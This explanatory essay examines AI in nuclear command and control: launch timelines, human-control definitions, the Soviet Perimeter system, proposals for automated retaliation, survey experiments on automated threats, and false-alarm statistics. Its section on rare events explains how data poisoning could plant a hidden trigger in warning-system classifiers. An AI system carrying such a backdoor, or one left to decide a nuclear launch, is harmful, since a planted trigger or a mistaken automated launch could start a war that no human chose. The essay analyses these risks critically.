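# The limits of AI in nuclear decision-making, entanglement and arms control

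## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to decide whether to use them and to carry out that decision. American planners call this requirement "always/never" because the weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and must never work otherwise. To meet it, governments have built networks of sensors, command posts, radios and procedures, which have included automation since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that recognises patterns, makes forecasts or answers questions in words, could now be used in several parts of these networks.

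How far people can rely on AI depends on the task. Detecting a rocket plume against cloud differs from telling a president what an adversary intends, or telling an inspector whether a treaty partner is cheating. The last two tasks bear on strategic decisions, which are choices about whether to threaten, use, limit or give up nuclear forces. Entanglement, the mixing of nuclear with conventional forces and networks, makes all three tasks harder because the same event could signal a nuclear or a conventional attack.

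The United States has published more about its nuclear decision procedures than the other nuclear-armed states have, so outsiders can reconstruct the American process almost minute by minute.

### The authority and the machinery

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though people often confuse them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first large AI project, makes the same distinction. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. It has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. NC3 consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to perform these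 functions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that U.S. nuclear command and control comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan says that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and that no official description covers the many ordinary military networks that feed into the nuclear ones.

The claim that there is "no AI in nuclear decisions" can be true of NC2, where a president chooses, but false of NC3, where software has filtered the president's information for decades. The terms also vary in meaning between countries. In China, NC3 refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

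### From the first detection to the launch order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of a U.S. launch decision. The timeline is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. It covers one case, a Russian missile attack on the United States, and counts in minutes from the Russian launch.

At minute 1 an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the rising missile and sends the data to several warning centres. The two most important are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. By minute 4 their teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. If they report medium or high confidence, then between minutes 4 and 9 officers notify the president and bring whichever advisers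 they can reach into a conference. STRATCOM's commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend one.

The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. Meanwhile, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers refine the predicted points of impact. At minute 17 the president names an option to officers in the Pentagon's war room, who ask for a code to prove his identity. They transmit the order between minutes 18 and 20, and the launch crews check it against their own codes by minute 22. The land-based missiles then leave their silos over five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers release their weapons after eight hours or more.

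American warning practice calls for two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes this rule as a guard against false alarms. On Blair's timeline, radar data arrive between minutes 10 and 15. The president therefore hears the options while the evidence still comes from satellites alone, and he is already considering a response when the radar data arrive.

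Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes three successive conferences: one to assess the warning data, a second to coordinate the response as the warning becomes more certain, and a third to oversee the sending of orders. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the participants. They advise but do not vote. According to Blair, some fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

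The president's options come from plans that STRATCOM has prepared in advance, and its planners can add others to fit the crisis. Once the president has chosen, the order goes out as a short encrypted message over several channels at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Two people must independently confirm and act on it, and no single person knows enough to arm or fire a weapon alone. Most weapons also have electronic locks that open only with authorised codes, and Hays notes that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down. These human checks can also fail. Blair reports knowing of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

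Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ, and none is official. Blair's schedule leaves seven minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, because he allots much of the half hour to confirming that the attack is real. The explainer *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives less than a minute for the briefing and less than ten minutes for the decision.

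On Blair's figures, the steps before and after the president's deliberation take ten minutes each, which leaves seven minutes to deliberate if the missiles take 27 minutes to arrive. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The routine steps alone would then take longer than the flight, so a president who followed them could not launch the silo-based missiles before impact.

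A common argument for AI is that faster processing would give leaders more time, but the same sum limits how much time it could add. Software that cut three minutes from the routine steps would raise Blair's seven minutes of deliberation to ten, which is a real gain. But some of the delay is physical, and software cannot remove it. A satellite cannot detect a plume before the rocket fires, and a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon.

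The time available for a nuclear decision varies. Shanahan says leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but between neighbours they may have much less than half an hour. After India struck a Pakistani air base with a cruise missile in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. This is one official's claim, made after the event, but Su and colleagues cite it as a sign of how strongly Pakistan might want faster, AI-assisted assessment.

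### Why the clock matters for stability

The half-hour schedule is meant to preserve the option to launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before warheads land. (US officials often call this "launch under attack", a phrase other writers reserve for a launch after the first detonations.) The option protects missiles in silos, whose locations an enemy knows. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer needs it, since most American weapons sit on submarines that such an attack could not reach. Those submarines give the United States a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The US government deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning or wait until the first detonations or the end of the attack.

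Su and colleagues use a two-part definition of strategic stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Arms race stability holds when neither side has a strong reason to build up its forces in response to the other. A state that doubts its second-strike capability has reason to fire early and to build up its forces, so the doubt damages both kinds of stability.

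Arms control is meant to preserve that stability through agreements that limit states' forces or what states do with them, and that provide ways to check that each side complies. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

### In, on and out of the loop

In discussions of AI and weapons, systems fall into three categories according to the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. An autonomous system, which selects and carries out actions without further human approval once activated, belongs to the second or third category.

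These are working definitions, and governments have not agreed on any of them. Su and colleagues observe that each state understands "human control" differently. An essay from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, treats the loop terms as settings between which a commander shifts authority as conditions change, rather than as fixed safeguards.

The phrase "human in the loop" also causes confusion when speakers don't say which action it covers. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of officers who all promised human involvement but meant different things by it. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara meant the president's decision to use a weapon. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, the planning director of the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, meant someone who makes sure that the transmitted data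 are right. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had made the broadest promise in his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, where he committed to a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision.

Requiring human control over every step that informs a nuclear decision is demanding. Since the 1960s, warning radars have used automated processing to remove clutter before an operator sees the data, and no person approves each deletion. A country can therefore keep a human in the loop at launch while software alone decides what counts as a missile. The phrase "human in the loop" is informative only when it is clear which step it applies to.

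### Five kinds of software and where they fit

"AI" covers programs that fail in different ways, so the kind matters as much as the place.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace how the system produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early warning runs on software of this kind, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. This form of automation is the oldest. American air-defence computers tracked bombers from radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites used automated recognition to separate missile plumes from their background.

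A classifier learns from examples to sort its inputs into categories, such as missile, space debris or reflected sunlight. Because no one writes its rules, they are hard to inspect, and its performance depends on how closely new events resemble the examples. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. A related use is sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder system draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, and according to Mishra and Reiner, it lets operators assess threats faster.

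A decision-support system is software that filters information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a human decision-maker. It can use rules, trained models or language models. Cotton gave the example of a president who asks for something that the existing plans do not contain, and TWZ quotes him saying that he would rather answer in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. This example fits a slow crisis, because on Blair's schedule the options already exist and the briefing lasts one minute. Hays describes a more ambitious version, which would model paths of escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time. The term "decision support" therefore covers both quick record-keeping, such as reporting the status of one's own forces, and judgements about intentions, such as predicting what Moscow will do next.

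Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large bodies of text that answer questions and recommend actions in words. No public account places one inside the launch process, but their output can influence it indirectly. The US military has launched GenAI.mil, a generative AI service for its own personnel, and *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes its rapid spread. An analyst can use such a tool to summarise reports, the summary can go into an intelligence assessment, and the assessment can shape what a commander tells the president, without anyone mentioning the tool. Shanahan considers this a more immediate risk than automated launch and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He called the LLMs of September 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for this kind of intelligence analysis. That judgement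 needs retesting as the models change, but the case for disclosure does not depend on it.

Agents are AI systems, usually built around an LLM, that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as searching files, running programs and changing settings. Shanahan expects militaries to adopt them and warns that enforcing limits on what an agent does will be far harder than directing it towards a task. The nearest-term use in NC3 is network defence. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA is developing autonomous agents that would protect military networks, and Hays sees a use for AI tools that detect jamming or intrusion and reroute traffic faster than operators could.

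Neuman made a related proposal that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for sending the launch order from the president to the crews. He argued that a human operator could not work out the safest path among so many signals. If so, the operator could hardly check the AI's choice either, and would be on the loop at best.

The table sets these uses against Blair's timeline.

| Step | Minutes after launch | AI in use or proposed | Public status |
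|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1–4 | Rule-based recognition of plumes and trajectories; trained classifiers to reject debris and reflections | Rules in use; classifiers under study |
| Threat assessment | 4–9 | Sensor fusion | Pathfinder in use at NORAD; wider fusion proposed |
| Options briefing | 9–10 | Decision support for force status and planning | In development at STRATCOM |
| President's deliberation | 10–17 | Models of escalation and adversary reactions; LLM text inside earlier assessments | Models proposed; extent of LLM influence unknown |
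| Sending the order | 17–20 | Choice of secure route; agents that defend networks | Routing proposed; AI work on cybersecurity under way |
| Crew checks and launch | 20–27 | Detection of anomalies in authentication | Proposed |

### What is publicly known in 2025 and 2026

American officials say they want AI in the nuclear enterprise and that it will not make the decision. In his 2025 statement, Cotton spoke of adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told STRATCOM's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon is modernising NC3 while integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem's trade-press report *STRATCOM*. Mishra and Reiner contrast this language with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI, and conclude that integration is gaining momentum.

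A change in vocabulary is weak evidence that equipment has changed, and a more recent assessment suggests otherwise. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. Work on them continues, for instance on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They say the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and it has used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations involving Iran.

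Outside experts also disagree on whether AI is in NC3 at all. Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that some components of NC3 already use AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each side counts as AI in NC3. Rule-based warning software has been part of NC3 for decades, and Pathfinder contributes to the warning picture. But Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put trained models at the points where people judge an attack or choose a response.

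If Scharre and Depp are right about priorities, AI will first reach American nuclear decisions through conventional intelligence and planning. That route is also harder to monitor, because it doesn't require anyone to approve AI for nuclear use.

Much less is public about Russia. Su and colleagues rely on Western studies, which find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay central to decisions on nuclear use. According to these studies, near-term Russian military thinking appears to be similar. These are outsiders' inferences about Russian opinion and provide little evidence about hardware. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for getting launch orders through if the leadership has died. Outsiders often say Russia has a launch-on-warning posture, but they don't know what software now filters its warning data.

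China's one major official statement on the subject is its November 2024 agreement with the United States that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other evidence comes from outside inference and unofficial remarks. China is thought to be building a layered warning network of satellites and radars, some designed to see over the horizon or detect stealthy aircraft, and to be pooling the data at joint command posts. The US government says China may be moving toward a launch-on-warning posture. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. According to Su and colleagues, nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. Trained classifiers and sensor fusion would be an obvious fit for a network built to support a decision within minutes, but it is not publicly known whether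 China has installed them.

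## Automated launch and the argument for it

American plans for AI leave the launch decision with the president. The Soviet Union went further toward automating launch in the 1980s, though its former officials disagree about how far. In 2019, two American analysts argued that the United States might have to go further too.

### What full delegation means

Full delegation removes humans from the loop at launch. A leader switches on a system that then detects an attack, determines that the conditions for retaliation hold, and sends the launch order. The leader has still made a choice, but before knowing whether an attack would come or what the evidence for it would look like. A system is fully delegated if, once it is on, no person could stop the launch by refusing.

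The purest example is the fictional system in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. According to Slate, sensors that detect a nuclear attack on Russian soil set off about 50 cobalt-jacketed bombs, even if the attack is an accident, and no human can stop them.

Several real arrangements resemble automated launch but leave somebody able to refuse. One is delegating the decision to another person. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. A commander in that position could still doubt the evidence and wait. Another is a pre-planned order, which specifies what the forces will do but still requires someone to decide whether to carry it out. STRATCOM's plans, for example, go unused until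 the president picks one. Launch on warning describes the timing of a launch, and a president can order it personally, while an automated system could wait for the first detonations before it fires.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leaders who could order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces. In response, the Soviets built Perimeter, which many writers call the Dead Hand. A West Hawaii Today article (2012) about Col. Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect the system, describes it as "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985.

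IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* draws on Thompson's (2009) reporting to describe the system's logic as a chain of checks. The system did nothing until someone switched it on. It then used radiation, ground shock and air pressure sensors to look for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether any communication link to the General Staff, the highest Soviet military command, still worked. If a link survived and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to order a counterattack. If no link worked, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

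In Blair's account, when the General Staff activates the system, it sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the weapons. The station can then transmit a launch order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and signal the nuclear missiles to fire, with no action by local crews. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked a test in which a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar range relayed an order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards a test area in Kamchatka.

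The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it provides no evidence about who or what would start the chain in a war, which the accounts disagree about.

Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. He concluded that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, gave a different account in an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. The design used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on a trusted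 general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

Other officials interviewed for the same study disagreed with one another, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets explored automatic launch but stopped because they found it too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military did deploy the automatic trigger, but would activate it only in a crisis. All of this testimony is from memory, and the record of Surikov's interview is a summary from the interviewer's notes. The evidence for the command rockets is strong, but there is no strong evidence that sensors alone could ever have launched them.

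By the refusal test, the system that Thompson describes is not full delegation. Software determines when authority passes to an officer, who then decides whether to use it. Yarynich told Thompson, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The officer would have had little freedom, since soldiers in the bunker had a checklist and were trained to follow it. In Blair's version, the team performs only mechanical steps, so Perimeter is close to full delegation.

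Moscow kept Perimeter secret, even though a system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson as saying that the Soviets also built it "to deter themselves", which partly explains the secrecy. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. But Surikov described a strong pressure to fire early. He said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively.

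### Lowther and McGiffin's argument

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed a more ambitious system than Perimeter. The president would decide in advance which response fits which kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They note that this differs from a dead man's switch because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Because it is meant to be fast, it would presumably also act before anything had exploded. As they describe it, the system would amount to full delegation, although elsewhere in the essay they write that AI is perhaps best suited to assisting humans.

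Their argument starts from shrinking warning times. Ballistic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, but an engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive undetected and destroy parts of NC3 before the main attack. The president might then be unable to detect the attack, decide and send an order in time.

At Mach 5, which is about 1.5 kilometres per second at high altitude, a missile covers some 540 kilometres in six minutes, so the six-minute figure implies a short range. A ship or submarine could get that close to Washington, but not to the missile silos in the interior. The danger is therefore mainly to the president and the command posts rather than to the weapons, and American submarines at sea could still retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin accept much of this. The first alternative they list is a stronger second-strike capability,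 for example with missiles on roads and railways, which they say could also deter an attacker. They object that it means accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to NC3 before any response. But automated retaliation, too, would prevent those deaths only if it deterred the attack.

The submarine objection holds only while submarines stay hidden. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, discussed whether future AI could make the oceans transparent. If it could, there would be more reason to worry about the ability to retaliate. That would not necessarily justify automating retaliation, because software can launch only the weapons that survive a first strike. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, made this point about Perimeter in an interview reported by the blog Russian Defense Policy. He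 said the system was working and had even been improved, but that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only its surviving missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin next argue that doubt about retaliation weakens deterrence. An adversary must believe that the United States will detect a launch and answer it with a devastating response. They are right that doubt weakens deterrence, but deterrence can survive a lot of it. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if the victim does, and let p be the probability of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so p must be below G/(G + L). If the loss from retaliation is fifty times the gain from a successful attack, p must be below about 2 percent. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent would not change such an attacker's choice.

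The calculation assumes that the attacker is safe if it does nothing. A government that expects to be attacked anyway may strike even at bad odds, and the Soviet interviews suggest that this is the more serious danger. Hines and colleagues concluded that American analysts had underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons. Doubt about their own ability to retaliate pushed those leaders towards striking first. Lowther and McGiffin's concern therefore has some historical support, but it applies best to a state with vulnerable forces. The Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles partly because its geography made submarines hard to deploy, a problem the United States does not have.

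The final step in the argument is that automation removes the doubt about retaliation. Retaliation would no longer fail because a president was dead, unreachable or too slow, but it could happen when nobody had attacked. Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and an automated launch could not be undone. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) draws a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, although the market recovered.

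If a mistaken launch would start a war about as bad as the one automation is supposed to prevent, automation helps only if it lowers the yearly risk of attack by more than it raises the yearly risk of a mistaken launch. An error risk of one in a thousand a year comes to about 3 percent over thirty years. Nobody has measured either effect, but a country with submarines at sea already deters most of the attacks that automation could deter, so the error risk would have to be extremely small for automation to help.

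Automation would also create new doubts, because a rival that hacked the system might disable retaliation or trigger it. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's NC3 did so. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that AI's failures are numerous, and that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but nuclear war offers no such practice. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and say their main concern is that decision time is shrinking, not whether the country builds this particular system.

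O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Chris McGuire, one of the former officials on ChinaTalk, wants AI throughout NC3, especially in early warning, but says a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. His approach would keep some of the speed of automated launch without delegating that decision. China, France, Britain and the United States have made official pledges of similar human control.

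### Commitment through automation

A separate argument for automation, which does not depend on warning times, comes from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. It concerns threats that would be irrational to carry out. If a state threatens nuclear attack over a limited dispute and its opponent can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. The opponent knows this, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

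Schelling answered that a state can gain by giving up some control over what happens next. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the decision is left to the other driver. Schelling also imagined two climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, which raises the risk of a fall for both and may frighten the other into giving way.

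States can increase the risk of nuclear war by making public threats, raising the alert level of their forces or giving launch authority to officers in the field, but in each case a person must still choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that computers do not take into account that using nuclear weapons may be irrational or enormously harmful, unless someone programs them to. A leader who activates an automated launch system gives up the chance to reconsider the threat before it is carried out.

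An automated launch system works as a commitment only if the opponent knows it exists and believes it is on, so a secret Perimeter could not have served this purpose. The opponent must also believe that nobody will switch the system off, so an override makes the system safer but weakens the commitment. Finally, the opponent must be able to stay safe by complying. If a sensor fault might trigger a launch anyway, giving way protects the opponent less. If both sides commit in this way, neither can back down to avoid war.

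### The experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, to test whether automation makes a threat more credible. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Every respondent first read a version in which the warning does not mention nuclear weapons, and then one in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

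This explicit threat came in two forms. In one, people kept control of the weapons. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch them automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this automated system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public. About half read each form of the explicit threat, which included a sentence saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 members of the public and left that sentence out, which made the two forms more alike and the test harder. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who read both forms in random order.

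Making the threat explicit had a clear effect in all three experiments. In the first, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The additional effect of automation was less consistent, as the table shows.

| Automated compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
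|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Lower, not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

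The theory predicts that automation makes people back down by making a launch seem more likely. The MPs became less willing to cross the line, but they did not think a launch was more likely. The second public sample did think so, yet its willingness to cross the line did not clearly fall. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a threat from a machine they could not bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The effect on MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

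*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) oversimplifies the result by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The MPs, who are closest to the people who would actually decide, did not find automated threats more credible. In their 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz concluded that this makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

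The accident figures raise a further problem for the theory. In the first experiment, automation raised the average perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line and of accidental use if it did not, by similar amounts. Complying with an automated threat therefore reduced the perceived risk by about as much as complying with a human one, yet automation still made respondents more opposed to crossing the line. They may have expected the system to be switched off if the crisis ended quickly, or they may have found the idea of it frightening.

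Threatening also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first public sample, both forms of explicit threat made respondents see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to these effects, perhaps because the explicit threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit. Any benefit from a threat comes during the crisis, while the drawbacks come later because rearmament takes years. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, but that a state would be most tempted if it feared losing its leadership to a first strike or was losing a conventional war.

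### Why a credible threat is not evidence of good judgement

The experiments measured what people believed about a hypothetical system after reading a few sentences about it. No software assessed a warning or chose a response, so the results cannot show whether a real system would distinguish an attack from a fault. The public respondents seem to have judged the threat's credibility separately from the system's reliability, because they found the automated threat more believable and also thought it more likely to be carried out by mistake.

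Credibility and good judgement can conflict. A system that launched at every suspicious radar return would pose a very credible threat, but it would be terrible at telling real attacks from false alarms. Schelling's logic favours a machine that cannot reconsider, whereas good judgement often requires reconsidering, for instance when the evidence is odd or waiting would do little harm. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal needs a system that can assess an attack correctly and match the response to it within minutes. Evidence that people would fear such a system gives no reason to think that anyone could build it.

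## False alarms and events too rare to learn from

A machine that retaliates must first recognise an attack, and so must the officers and software that warn a president. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, each from a single aircraft, and no state has used nuclear weapons in war since. The officers, and the engineers who build and test missile warning systems, therefore have no real example of a large nuclear attack to learn from.

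### What the missing examples do to training

In the late 1980s, NORAD's warning centre received data on up to 600 real missile launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. A classifier can learn from such records what a rocket plume looks like. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report on two false alarms, explains that American satellites already did something similar, comparing each infrared signal with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Deciding whether a launch is part of an attack is a different task, and none of the thousands of launches in the records was part of one.

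Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers believe about the enemy, such as how many missiles it would fire, from where and in what order. Software trained on the simulation learns those beliefs. It may also overfit, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training data. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. The algorithm could learn warning signs that mean little in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

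Real peacetime data have a different weakness: they don't show what a crisis looks like. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, considers this one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port, aircraft disperse, and an enemy may jam radars or destroy them with conventional weapons. A classifier trained on peacetime data would first encounter these conditions when a mistake would do the most harm.

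An adversary could also deliberately corrupt the training data, which is called data poisoning. By adding examples to the training set, the adversary might teach the software to ignore a certain flight path, or to raise an alarm on a signal that the adversary can send at will. The software would behave normally until the trigger appeared, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the tampering. The Arms Control Association adds that poisoning may also endanger the state that does it, because a state that trusts its sabotage too much may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The association names no case of data poisoning in a warning system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that workshop participants also rated the risk as high, partly because people still know little about how and when these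 models fail.

Although rule-based software has no training set to poison, its rules come from the same untested beliefs about what an attack would look like. Human officers have never seen an attack either, but they can draw on knowledge from outside the warning data, such as what a government would hope to gain from a war.

### What an alarm means

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it sounds an alarm, if the event it looks for is rare enough. Bayes' rule gives the exact figure. Let a be the probability of an attack on a given day before any alarm, d the probability that the detector catches an attack, and f the probability of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

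da / (da + f(1 − a)).

Suppose a detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, and the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. In a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 999 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

The one-in-a-million figure is a base rate, meaning how often an event occurs before any particular evidence is considered. In a severe crisis, the rate might be far higher. The false-alarm rate might rise too, because forces are moving, the enemy is jamming, and operators have made their sensors more sensitive.

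| Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks in every row, and the screen would look the same in all three. Whether a leader should believe the alarm depends largely on how likely the adversary was to attack that day, a political estimate that no infrared satellite can supply. A leader already convinced that war is coming will find almost any alarm persuasive. Bayes' rule supports that reading if the conviction is sound, but applying the rule does not test the conviction itself.

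### How long it takes to check a false-alarm rate

The calculation assumes that the detector's error rates are known, but confirming a false-alarm rate by observation takes a long time. If the true rate is f per day, the chance of n days in a row without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/f. After n days without a false alarm, an observer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

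Confirming that the system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take 300,000 days without a false alarm, or some 820 years. If one occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 1,300 years. The detection rate is even harder to confirm, because showing that the system misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 would take about 3,000 real attacks, all of them detected.

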